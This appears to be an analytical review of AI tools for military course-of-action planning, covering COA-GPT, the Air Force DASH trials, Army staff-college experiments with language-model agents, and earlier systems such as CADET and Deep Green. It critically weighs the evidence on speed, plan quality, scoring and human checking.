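The researchers chose one scenario because Weasel wrongly left out every plan in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Average scores did not fall in that scenario, but some participants repeated the omission. The paper gives their number as three in one place and five elsewhere. Only one person made the same mistake when working by hand.

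Four of the five people who copied Weasel's omission had written their own options before seeing the program's. Hayes and colleagues conclude that writing first did not protect people from the program's mistake, unlike in an earlier study of flight planning. The numbers are too small to support much either way. Two of the three methods had people write first, so three or four of the five copiers would be expected to come from those methods if order made no difference. One of those methods also made people choose between complete sets of options, so anyone who picked Weasel's set took the omission with it.

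### Gallitelli's criticism

COA-GPT has drawn interest, but also criticism from officers. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major writing in a Marine Corps University journal, argues that the system treats war as something a planner can see completely and measure exactly.

Gallitelli objects most to the scoring. During the Vietnam War, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the figures, which were in any case a poor measure of the enemy's will to keep fighting. Gallitelli sees the same danger in a score based on units destroyed. It could rank a plan that kills the most enemies above one that goes around them, or reward a tactical victory that harms the wider campaign.

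The scoring rules support part of this, since they awarded nothing for taking the objective. But the score did not shape COA-GPT's plans. It does not appear in the published prompts, and nobody trained the model on it. The reinforcement-learning programs did learn from the score, so Gallitelli's related warning about "tactical overfitting" (plans that suit only the simulated world) fits them better. With COA-GPT, the risk is that a commander who sees a score beside each plan may pick the highest-scoring one without asking what the score leaves out.

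Gallitelli's criticism about uncertainty is stronger. The model received the exact position of every enemy unit, which no real staff has, so the test does not show how COA-GPT would handle a false report or an undetected enemy battalion. Gallitelli also criticizes the fixed commands and treats the higher friendly losses as evidence against them. Goecks and Waytowich said only that the two might be connected.

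Another objection is that language models can give wrong answers in a convincing tone, without showing how they reached them. Gallitelli cites a study of AI-written bibliographies in which ChatGPT 3.5 got two of ten answers right and Google's Bard got four. This is weak evidence about tactical planning today, because both chatbots are long out of date and compiling a bibliography is very different from planning an operation. COA-GPT's results also come from an old model, from 2023, and the much stronger models that have replaced it may not make the same mistakes.

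Goecks and Waytowich had conceded some of these points a year earlier. They called the enemy in their tests simplistic and planned to replace it with one with its own intentions and strategy. They also wanted to test COA-GPT on other terrain and with other forces. They offered no alternative to scoring by crossings and losses.

Gallitelli does not want the Army to abandon the idea, and credits COA-GPT with speed, consistency and less work for the staff. But some of the praise goes beyond the evidence, such as the claim that the system can produce dozens of alternatives with different maneuvers, which the experiment did not try. Gallitelli also writes that the doctrine in the prompt ensures plans that follow standard principles, but that doctrine is five sentences of terminology, which is probably too little to ensure that.

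The article also sketches a "COA-GPT 2.0" that would give each plan estimates of confidence and risk instead of a single score, and treat enemy positions as guesses that change with new evidence. It would also revise orders during the battle, or carry rules prepared in advance for likely surprises. Gallitelli wants doctrine to spell out how commanders validate, question or reject the machine's output. Like the approvals that keep a human "in the loop", these safeguards apply only once the output exists.

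### COA-GPT at Fort Irwin

The Army has since turned COA-GPT into a testbed where researchers can try out different components. It was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from July 17 to 29, 2026. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), an Army Research Laboratory press article from that period, describes two main changes.

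Researchers can now swap components without rebuilding the system, so they are no longer tied to one language model. Leaders can also give instructions by drawing on a shared map, through an interface developed with Hyssos Tech. Program manager Amar Marathe says a major difficulty is conveying intent to machines across a scattered team of soldiers and systems. A drawing may convey intent better than a typed paragraph.

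Drawing also makes it easier for people to write the first option themselves. A commander who draws an arrow for every battalion, rather than just circling an objective, leaves the software little to do but complete the plan. Finding out how much the leaders at Fort Irwin drew would require the saved drawings.

Marathe says, "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI—we are arming them with it." But in 2024, Goecks and Waytowich listed a reduced need for personnel among the benefits of tools like theirs. The two statements are compatible if smaller headquarters free soldiers for other work, though staff in the plans cell might still consider themselves replaced.

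The Army Research Laboratory plans to study how generative AI changes the responsibilities of planning staffs, which mental skills planners will need most, and how best to organize the work. Such a study could supply what the 2024 experiment lacked, especially if some staffs write their options before they see the software's. The article reports feedback from soldiers only in general terms, with no scores and no comparison with an unaided staff.

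Other AI tools are at the same experimental stage as COA-GPT. In January, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that none of the six AI tools in one experiment in the Air Force's DASH trials was ready for operational use. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers turn battlefield data into decision dominance tool for NGC2* describes Project Odin, another tool that recommends courses of action meant to guide the staff.

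### A design that starts before the options

COA-GPT starts after people have stated the mission. The architecture that Park and colleagues proposed in 2026 would start one step earlier and continue one step further than COA-GPT.

A language model would read the order from higher headquarters and extract its purpose, its limits, and the assigned and implied tasks. Other software would build a picture of the enemy by taking a template of how enemy doctrine arranges a force, fitting it to the terrain and correcting it with sightings. Where nobody had seen a unit that doctrine predicts, a generative model would estimate its position and mark it with a dashed line. The dashed line would at least show the uncertainty that Gallitelli found missing from COA-GPT, although a commander in a hurry may pay little attention to it.

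The system would then generate friendly courses of action, play each against the most likely enemy course of action, and recommend the one with the best chance of success. A plan chosen this way may fail badly if the enemy takes the second most likely course instead. FOX-GA had some protection against a wrong guess about the enemy because it averaged its results over six enemy plans.

Park and colleagues also suggest that one AI model could write both the enemy's courses of action and the friendly ones if it had learned enemy doctrine. This would save work, but a maneuver the model never generates would be missing from both sides of the war game.

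For COA development, they claim that current AI can generate "all possible CoA options" if it is given the routes, the enemy's positions and the available forces. Their example is a battalion that has to secure a hill and a road, and they admit that real cases are more complicated. Even FOX-GA's very coarse description of a single brigade attack allowed 45 billion combinations, so a staff could read only a selection of the options. The important design choice is how to make that selection, and the proposal includes no counterpart to FOX-GA's families.

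Park and colleagues have not tested the architecture and leave validation by simulation to future work. They consider mission analysis the step that demands the most precision, but in their design a machine would write the first draft of that step too. Planners would start with both a problem statement and solutions written by a machine, which would make an error in the problem statement harder to notice.

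### Agent Network

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, launched a much larger program in June 2026. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the official announcement, says AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

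These options may not be courses of action in the full sense. The announcement mostly concerns targeting, and Defense One (2026) described the output as targeting options. Choosing which radar to strike is a much smaller decision than planning a river crossing. Other accounts describe a wider scope. A Fudan University analysis of US military AI cites a January press release that included campaign planning among the project's uses, and MeriTalk reported that human-supervised agents would support operational planning as well as predictive targeting. Agent Network is a COA generator only insofar as it does this planning.

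The Department of War states that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It also promises rigorous testing and oversight during development. The announcement does not mention whether a staff will write its own options before it sees the agents' options, or whether it will see the agents' options before the commander does. If agents scan all day and present options within seconds, the staff may rarely have written anything first, unless a headquarters deliberately holds the agents' options back.

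Agent Network could reach many users. It builds on command-and-control work by Palantir that also underpins the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI system for intelligence and targeting. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to a Pentagon official cited in September in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), but that figure does not show how many people receive options from Agent Network.

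Outsiders may find it hard to learn more. The office in charge has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that experts were urging it to publish more about its work, as it had under its old name.

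## Tools that work alongside the planners

A tool can work alongside planners in two ways. In the first, people and the tool work on the same problem separately, and an observer compares the results. This shows what the staff produces by itself, which nobody can see when the tool writes first. The US Air Force and the Army's staff college have both run such comparisons. In the second, planners write their own plans and consult the tool when they want to, as students did at the Marine Corps' staff college.

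### The DASH trials

In 2025 the Air Force held three trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each, software companies and a team of military programmers had about two weeks to build and test tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

Each trial covered a different part of the job. DASH-1, in April, was about working out which battlefield actions, such as striking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one, are possible, permissible and desirable. DASH-2, in July, was about choosing the best weapon for a target. DASH-3, in September, was about writing "battle courses of action", one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

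A battle course of action is much smaller than the courses of action in an Army headquarters. The software takes a weapon already matched to a target and adds whatever else is needed during the attack, according to *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), an official account of a later trial. In Henley's earlier official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, gives the example of a bomber. It may be able to approach from several directions, each with its own risks and its own needs for refueling, intelligence and suppression of air defenses. Officers and reporters also use "course of action" for the output of DASH-2, which was smaller still.

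*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the two phases of DASH-1. Battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. Average decision time fell to a seventh of its earlier level. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had handled alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate.

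The same mixed staff of Americans and Canadians took part in both phases, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. They had already practiced on one scenario when they received the tools. Practice may explain some of the sevenfold gain, but probably not all of it. Giving half the crews the tools first would have shown how much practice contributed.

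### Faster plans with quieter mistakes

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, gave the best-known figures from DASH-2 in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that operators using traditional methods wrote three options in about 16 minutes, while the tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the machine plans would not have worked, and the mistakes were subtle.

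General Claude told reporters that a tool might match a target with a weapon that has an infrared sensor but overlook the cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. "Hallucination" is a misleading word for this mistake, because the target and the weapon both exist and the pairing would be fine on a clear day. An operator who knows infrared sensors and has the forecast would catch the mistake quickly, but someone checking only whether the weapon is in range would miss it.

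Official accounts of the same trial are more positive. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and a single correction to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. This is consistent with General Claude's warning if the operators also made many mistakes, but neither account gives the operators' validity rate.

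Even with equal error rates, the tool gives staff more to check. If 70 percent of options are valid, a set of three contains about one bad option, and a set of ten contains about three.

Two of the companies went far beyond ten, each producing more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. It's unclear from the accounts how many of the 300 were different ideas and how many were the same idea with a different aircraft or a later start. Counting families of solutions, as Hayes and Schlabach did for FOX-GA, would show much more about the range of options than the total does.

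### The 97 percent and the 48 percent

DASH-3 has attracted the most attention because the best tool beat the operators on quality as well as speed. Seven development teams took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

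Henley reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to write courses of action, and that evaluators judged 48 percent of these viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them scored 97 percent. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), a commentary on the future of headquarters, explains viability as essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces.

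That score is close to the Army's feasibility test, but it doesn't measure whether the options were acceptable or distinguishable, so a tool could score 97 percent by producing a hundred versions of the same airstrike.

The conditions favored the software. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organizers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training. The organizers gave them one hour for problems involving several services and pressed them to decide immediately. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to work with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and performance data they were used to.

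Before the trial, people and tools received the same briefing package of about 20 pages. It ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers that listed each one's chance of defeating a given target. The operators often felt overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered the figures, while the best software retained all of them.

The 48 percent therefore partly measures how well people remember unfamiliar numbers under stress. A program that looked up the right figure on request might have raised it a good deal without writing any options. The published results include no group with that kind of help, so they can't separate the benefit of machine-written options from that of having accurate figures.

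The company behind the best tool had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts of the briefing for the software. The "under a minute" figure does not include the time this took. A headquarters facing a new enemy, or using a new set of spreadsheets, would need someone to repeat this work before the tool could write anything useful.

The comparison also sets the best tool's 97 percent against 48 percent for the operators as a whole. A fair comparison would match the best of the seven tools with the best human crew, but the Air Force accounts don't give that crew's score. They also omit the other tools' scores and the number of options used to calculate each percentage.

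The high score also does not show that developers had solved General Claude's problem with clouds. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A tool that has been told an airfield is closed may still send an infrared weapon into cloud.

Still, 97 percent is a high score regardless of the comparison group. It shows that software can satisfy many constraints at once when someone has prepared the data well. The comparison with people is much weaker evidence. Measuring the gap would require a trial on familiar problems, with the same prepared data for both sides.

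### Together or apart?

Breaking Defense described DASH-3 as a contest between AI tools and military personnel, while Henley wrote that the development teams "partnered with" the operators. In the terms used for the four bridges, the first description would mean separate teams, while the second could mean almost any arrangement.

The earlier trials help explain this. DASH-1 and DASH-2 both began with crews working unaided while the developers watched to see what would help. The final demonstrations compared how people performed with and without the tools.

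DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports on DASH-2, part of which its reporter watched. When an order came in, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking, and the battle manager chose from it. Developers often sat beside the operators during these 45-minute simulations and changed the software in response to their comments.

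DASH-3 seems to have followed the same pattern. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosted the trials, says that the lab first sets a baseline and then measures any new capability against it. Ohlund says the organizers rotated operators of different nationalities and experience levels through the trial. The operators probably worked without the tools for the baseline and with them in other runs. The 97 percent figure apparently refers to the software's output, since Ohlund speaks of "machine-generated recommendations", but it is unclear from the accounts whether operators corrected any options before the scoring.

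In the runs with tools, the software mostly worked before the operators rather than alongside them, because a battle manager who picks from a ranked list sees the machine's options before writing any. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, called the output "a solid starting point to build from" and described some of it as "about 80% solutions". Her estimate is compatible with the 97 percent, which is the share of options that could work, because she was describing how close some of them were to a finished plan.

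The Air Force seems to want this order. After DASH-1, Breaking Defense described the goal as an AI staff officer that writes reports, recommendations and first drafts of plans but does not issue orders to use lethal force.

Ohlund defines a human "in the loop" as one who helps create the decision, and a human "on the loop" as one who lets the computer make, sort and rank all the recommendations and then makes some final decisions. A battle manager who approves each choice from a ranked list would therefore be on the loop by Ohlund's definition but in the loop by Annett and Giordano's, which requires only approval. Ohlund's definition is more useful for working out where the options came from, but readers of a press release can't tell which definition the spokesperson is using.

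None of the accounts describes anyone combining the human and machine options for a commander, as the officer at the river did at 20:00. The Air Force kept the two sets separate to measure the tools. It remains unknown whether a mixed set would have been more varied than either half or would merely have contained many duplicates.

### Ninety-five seconds per plan

General Claude expects people to keep checking machine plans for the foreseeable future. The DASH-2 figures roughly indicate how much time they have for these checks.

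The operators took 16 minutes to write three options, while the software took eight seconds to write ten. If one person checks all ten in turn, the software saves time only if the checks average less than about 95 seconds each.

That may be enough time to compare a weapon with a weather report, but it is far too short to wargame a plan by hand. Several people could share the checking, but they could do no other work during that time.

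A crew that needs only three valid options can stop checking once it has found them. If 70 percent of the options are valid, as with the tool in the official account, the checker has to look at about 4.3 on average (3 divided by 0.7), which leaves roughly 3 minutes 40 seconds for each. If 90 percent are valid, the checker has about 4 minutes 45 seconds for each.

Both figures assume that the checker misses nothing and that each option has an independent chance of being wrong. The second assumption is doubtful, because a tool that ignores clouds in its first option will probably ignore them in the other nine. This could save time, since the crew can reject all ten options after finding the error once, but they then have to fix the tool or write options themselves.

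Checking 300 options for a problem at 95 seconds each would take nearly eight hours. People will read little beyond the top of the list, so the software's ranking determines which options they see. According to Ohlund, the DASH-2 tools ranked their options by the commander's intent and the changing situation. If the ranking reflects that intent poorly, an excellent plan may be ranked fortieth, and nobody will see it.

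In a later trial, a two-week event in May 2026 called MASH, the Air Force linked tools for all three DASH functions, with each tool's output going to the next. Airmen and members of the Space Force served as both operators and evaluators. Captain Adam Sochia told Henley that a single tasking had taken the crew 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six in the same time, which suggests about eight to twelve minutes each.

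| Trial | Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 | Time per option, tool against people (General Claude's figures) | 400 times |
| DASH-2 | Time for a set of options, tool against people (General Claude's figures) | 120 times |
| DASH-2 | Time to make recommendations, tool against people (Ohlund's figure) | 16 times |
| DASH-3 | Time to write courses of action, tool against people | More than 19 times |
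| DASH-1 | Average decision time, people with tools against people without | 7 times |
| MASH | Taskings completed, one crew with the tool against the same crew without | 5 or 6 times |

The tools alone were between 16 and 400 times faster than people, but people using the tools were only five to seven times faster than people without them. The time people spend reading, checking and choosing would account for much of the difference. But the tasks were not identical, and Sochia's figure is one captain's estimate after a week of practice. The two officers' figures for DASH-2 are hard to reconcile. Ohlund's figure would make more sense if it included the time people spent choosing, but Ohlund applied it to the machines' recommendations.

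Better figures may follow, since analysis of the MASH data was still under way when Ohlund spoke to reporters for DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The early trends also showed much faster decisions. Another DASH in the summer of 2026 again compared unaided runs with runs that used the companies' software. Henley gives no viability scores in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, but reports that new software let vendors and operators see measurements from each run immediately.

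A fivefold gain would be very valuable to a crew with more orders than it can handle. But it requires different planning than a 400-fold gain, because the number of qualified people would still limit how many plans a headquarters can use.

### Fourteen students against two

In a comparison at the Army's Command and General Staff College, a team of 14 students did mission analysis the traditional way and a team of two did it with AI agents, according to Small Wars Journal. Neither team went on to write courses of action.

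The two students built their agents on Palantir Vantage, a platform that let them feed doctrine and the exercise documents to a language model. One agent read everything and listed the tasks, limits, assumptions and available forces. Another played the intelligence specialist, with access only to the basic order, the intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine. A third combined their work into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and proposed criteria for judging courses of action.

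A fourth agent turned all this into a briefing. It did not receive the original documents, so it could not detect anything the first three had left out.

The human staff took about five hours. The AI-assisted pair took two, one to set up the agents and one to produce the results. The published breakdown for the human staff lists 4.5 hours of analysis, half an hour of making slides and half an hour of rehearsal, which comes to 5.5 hours rather than five. The total may leave out the rehearsal, or some of the work may have overlapped. The saving was three hours by the published total and three and a half by the breakdown.

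Either way, the difference in labor was larger than the difference in time. Fourteen people working for five hours put in 70 person-hours, while the pair put in four. A unit that kept its agents from one mission to the next could also save most of the setup hour.

But a staff gets more from mission analysis than a briefing. By the end of the slower version, 14 people had read the order and argued about what it meant. In COA development, any of them could then use that knowledge to object that an option needed more fuel or ignored an obstacle. In the faster version, only two people had worked through the problem, and they had spent half their time building software. The trial ended with mission analysis, so it didn't test whether this would have made the later options worse.

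In the evaluation, the AI team's briefing scored 60 percent equivalence to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on graphics. The agents could describe a map of obstacles accurately but couldn't draw it, and the intelligence section scored only 30 percent. They ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, which is several generations old, so this weakness may be poor evidence about current tools.

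Equivalence is an awkward measure because a score of 100 percent meant an exact match with the human product, even where the human product was worse. According to the article, the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students'. An agent's statement could lose as many points for being better than the students' as for being worse. The article doesn't explain how the evaluators converted their impressions into percentages, and they had only one pair of briefings to compare.

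The AI briefing also lacked some elements, such as risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions. The missing risk assessments could matter a great deal for COA development, because Brender's method for writing distinguishable options starts from those risks. A staff working only from the AI briefing would have had to identify the risks before using the method.

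The article takes seriously the objection that a polished product can hide unresolved disagreement. Fourteen people may discover over several hours that they disagree about which task matters most, while an agent will write a smooth mission statement without raising the question. The article responds that people should check the output as skeptically as they would any staff recommendation. That would help catch factual mistakes, but it would do less to reveal disagreements that never arose because the people who would have had them took no part in the planning.

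Running both teams, as the college did, avoids this problem and adds a second reading of the order. But it saves no labor, since the 14 still do all their work. An overstretched brigade is unlikely to run both for routine missions, although a check on the problem statement seems worth two extra people when the mission is important.

### A tool on call

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College tested the looser arrangement over the 2024–25 academic year, giving a small number of students access to a language-model tool in four of its five planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on student surveys and on usage data from the company that supplied the tool. One author was on the college's faculty and the other was a graduate of the college.

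Students were far more likely to use the tool early in the joint planning process, especially during mission analysis, than in the later steps. Those who kept using it reported better answers later. Chapa and Cantu suggest this may be because a self-selected group persisted and improved. Students who were getting poor answers may also have stopped using it.

Chapa and Cantu attribute the early peak to the kind of thinking each step requires. Mission analysis calls for divergent thinking, which produces new ideas and insights. Later steps rely more on convergent thinking, which groups those ideas and narrows them down. In their view, a language model helps more when a team wants new ideas than when it is trying to settle on a few.

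The explanation is plausible but doesn't fit COA development very well. That step also requires new ideas, since the options have to be distinguishable. If the tool was mainly useful for widening the range of ideas, planners should have used it a lot there too.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Mission analysis produces a lot of text, which suited the agents in the Army trial, while COA development relies mainly on a map and sketches. Students may also have had a favorite plan by then, as Schmitt and Klein would predict, and seen no reason to ask for others. Or the novelty may have worn off. Chapa and Cantu report that many students began enthusiastic but inexperienced, struggled to get useful products from the tool and became frustrated.

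Students also used the tool less in their own fields than outside them. An Army artillery officer told Chapa and Cantu about being much keener to use it when assigned to plan supply or information operations. The officer expected it to handle the basics of an unfamiliar field well, but the advanced points of artillery less well.

In the final exercise, larger staffs let many students work in their own specialties, and these students felt little need for the tool. Those who consulted it often got answers they already knew. Expertise was not the only change, since the teams were also bigger and the exercise came at the end of the year.

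In small groups, students also tended to settle questions, debate options and improve products by talking to each other, often instead of using the software. Chapa and Cantu regard this as a problem of team design and want set checkpoints at which teams must use AI output. But it also has an advantage, because a group that has developed three options without the tool can later compare them with the tool's options.

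The college's evidence is limited. Chapa and Cantu publish no usage rates, so readers can't tell whether use fell by a quarter or almost to nothing. Prompt counts wouldn't reliably measure influence either, because one of the few students with access could ask 50 questions about abbreviations without affecting the plan, or change every option on the map by asking a single question and repeating the answer aloud.

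If the pattern holds elsewhere, planners may use a tool that is available throughout the process mostly before COA development. It would then affect the options mainly through the problem statement, facts and assumptions that planners bring to that stage. A commander who asked who had used the tool to write courses of action would learn little about how much it had shaped the plan.

The pattern also means that the people who consult the tool most are the least able to check it. An artillery officer gets more from asking about supply than about artillery, but is less likely to notice if an answer about supply leaves out, say, the time needed to unload the trucks.

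The operators in DASH-2 faced the same difficulty. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that an RC-135 reconnaissance plane came to mind automatically when something needed investigating. A satellite might do the job without endangering the plane, and Mucheberger valued software that suggests things "you wouldn't have otherwise thought of". But Mucheberger also admitted to lacking the training to fully use other services' systems. In a large headquarters, a space specialist could check the suggestion, but a small team may not have one, which is often why it asked the software.

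## Tools that test or complete a plan written by people

Once planners have drafted a course of action, a tool can fill in its details, wargame it against an enemy or criticize it. Developers were building such tools in the 1990s, and some chose this order because they wanted people to devise the plan.

### CADET: from a sketch to a schedule

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, turned an officer's sketch into a detailed schedule. Its development began in 1996, according to *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016). *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how it worked and how its plans compared with those of human staffs.

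The officer entered the usual sketch and statement, which gave CADET between 2 and 20 broad tasks, such as seizing a hill or attacking an enemy company. The program broke these into smaller tasks using rules based on the knowledge of experienced planners. It worked in batches of 10 to 20 tasks. For each batch, it assigned units, times and routes and estimated losses and supplies before starting the next, because a unit that runs low on fuel or arrives ten minutes late may have to do something different. A finished plan could contain 500 actions, and a laptop of the time took about 20 seconds to produce it.

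CADET also used rules to predict the enemy's likely reaction to a friendly action and choose a friendly response. For example, when one unit passes through another's defensive line, both are vulnerable to artillery. If enemy guns were in range, CADET added an enemy bombardment to the plan, followed by friendly tasks to locate the guns and fire back. It didn't go beyond the friendly response because Kott and colleagues found that longer chains added detail without making the plan more useful.

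CADET's developers rejected methods from game theory partly because those would have generated their own strategy instead of following the officer's. As a result, CADET had little ability to devise a sophisticated maneuver and depended on the officer's sketch for one.

To test the quality of CADET's plans, the researchers took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises, along with the original sketches and the synchronization matrices that human staffs had written by hand. CADET produced matrices from the same sketches, and a retired officer edited them lightly, changing or deleting no more than 2 to 3 percent of the entries. The researchers made a handmade-looking and a computer-looking version of every matrix and added spelling mistakes to CADET's. Nine Army and Marine officers each graded four packages without knowing whether a human staff or CADET had produced them.

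The judges gave CADET's plans a mean grade of 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4. A grade of 5 meant typical current quality, so they rated both slightly below that. Each side won two of the five scenarios, and they tied in the fifth.

Kott and colleagues call the difference in grades statistically insignificant, but the experiment was too small to show that CADET's plans were as good as the staffs'. The grades had a standard deviation of about 2. If the 36 gradings split evenly between human and CADET plans, the margin of error on the difference between the average grades is roughly 1.3 points, so CADET's plans could have been noticeably worse or noticeably better.

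The saving in labor is easier to believe. Kott and colleagues put the work at about 0.4 person-hours per plan with CADET and 16 without it. The 16 is an estimate from people who knew similar exercises, because nobody had recorded the staffs' hours. The 0.4 leaves out the time needed to enter the sketch. Even if that took a full hour, CADET would still have cut the work by more than 90 percent.

Users had trouble reading CADET's output, even though it was in the familiar matrix format. Kott and colleagues suggest that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but poorly as an explanation of somebody else's. A staff learns why the engineers have to move at 02:00 by filling in the matrix by hand. If it instead receives 500 finished entries, it has to work out the reasons afterward or take the entries on trust.

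### Deep Green

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a much more ambitious program called Deep Green in 2008. Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overturned plans before anyone could carry them out. In AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, written before the work began, Surdu contrasts the program with research on computers that generate options for people to choose from. In Deep Green, people would generate the options, and the software would show how they might turn out.

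The design had three main parts:

- Commander's Associate would let officers draw a course of action on a screen and explain it aloud.
- Blitzkrieg would play the friendly options against the enemy's and produce a range of very different outcomes. If two forces met, one might collapse, one might withdraw and leave the other to decide whether to pursue, or both might fall back with heavy losses.
- Crystal Ball would compare those outcomes with reports from the real operation. When a bad one became more likely, it would prompt the staff to write new options.

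In the first phase, DARPA wanted the system to analyze three options for each side in under 30 minutes. By the end of the third phase, it wanted the same analysis in three minutes. USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) puts one university institute's share of the funding at $5.9 million.

The drawing interface is the part that was clearly built. Army Technology reported that the third-phase contract went to Adapx, for software that turns speech and sketches into digital courses of action. Adapx finished it, and Army and Marine organizations adopted it for writing exercise plans. The software wasn't designed to plan by itself. A user could draw a line on a map, say a few words and get a correctly labeled route, then send the plan to an existing simulator.

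There is no comparable sign that Blitzkrieg or Crystal Ball reached users. Deep Green therefore shows that software can help people write down a plan faster, but it offers little evidence on the more interesting half of the idea, that a machine continuously testing plans would lead staffs to write more options.

### Nine turns in three hours

Language models have since made it much easier to build a program that referees a war game. Hauck (2026) reports in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* that students and instructors built one in a little over a week with software the Army already had.

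On November 12, 2025, two groups of 16 officers used an AI agent in a war game, after spending three days writing courses of action for a large joint force in the Indo-Pacific. In each turn, staff sections entered their units' tasks, purposes and locations in a spreadsheet. The agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on what happened, with tables of losses, new positions and fuel stocks. The officers took 60 to 90 seconds to check this output and corrected it if necessary before moving on.

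According to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, two groups using AI completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand completed one or two. Nine appears to be the total for both groups. If they played separately, each completed four or five turns, and the advantage over a manual team was about half as large as the nine-turn figure suggests.

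The article also counts the nine turns as equivalent to 900, because the agent ran many random variations within each one. This is a stretch, because a hundred variations on one set of assumptions about enemy missiles give a steadier average but don't test the assumptions or let either side try a different move.

The officers often had to overrule the agent. They raised the enemy's lethality when the model underestimated missile salvos, corrected optimistic loss estimates and stopped supply sites from moving without orders. Most of these corrections made the game harder for the friendly side. A staff in a hurry might skip them, especially if the optimistic result favored the plan it already liked.

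### The prompt that favored friendly forces

*Accelerating Decision-Making*, in Small Wars Journal, describes another wargame at the college that looked at where such optimism might come from. An agent refereed the game, which had two courses of action. For the first, the officers used a highly structured prompt that listed every friendly action by function, such as maneuver, artillery and supply. The results consistently favored friendly forces, and people often had to step in to keep them realistic.

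For the second course of action, the officers ran two agents in parallel. They gave one the same kind of structured prompt as before and the other a simpler prompt with only the main effort and the key tasks. They found the second agent's results far more realistic and concluded that too much detail had kept the model from reasoning independently.

That may be right, but the structured prompt also described everything the friendly force would do and left the enemy's response to the model. A page of well-coordinated friendly actions may simply read like an account of a successful attack. A third agent, with an equally detailed list of enemy actions, would have helped separate the two explanations. The officers published no scores for either prompt and compared them on only one course of action, so the size of the effect is unknown.

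The officers used their own judgment to decide whether results were realistic, and the third turn of the game called that judgment into question. A friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down a defending force of more than five. In the agent's output, the battalion would keep 75 percent of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40 percent. The staff thought this far too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, the agent's explanation was the aircraft and artillery supporting the attack, and the officers realized they had assumed this support would have little effect. They then reran the turn with weaker support.

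| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The exchange exposed an assumption that nobody on the staff had stated, which is one of the main purposes of a war game. The reruns show only that the agent's figures fall when support weakens. A model whose figures were 20 points too high throughout would produce the same pattern, so the article is wrong to treat the reruns as proof that the agent's logic was sound.

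### Rules, stories and both sides of the game

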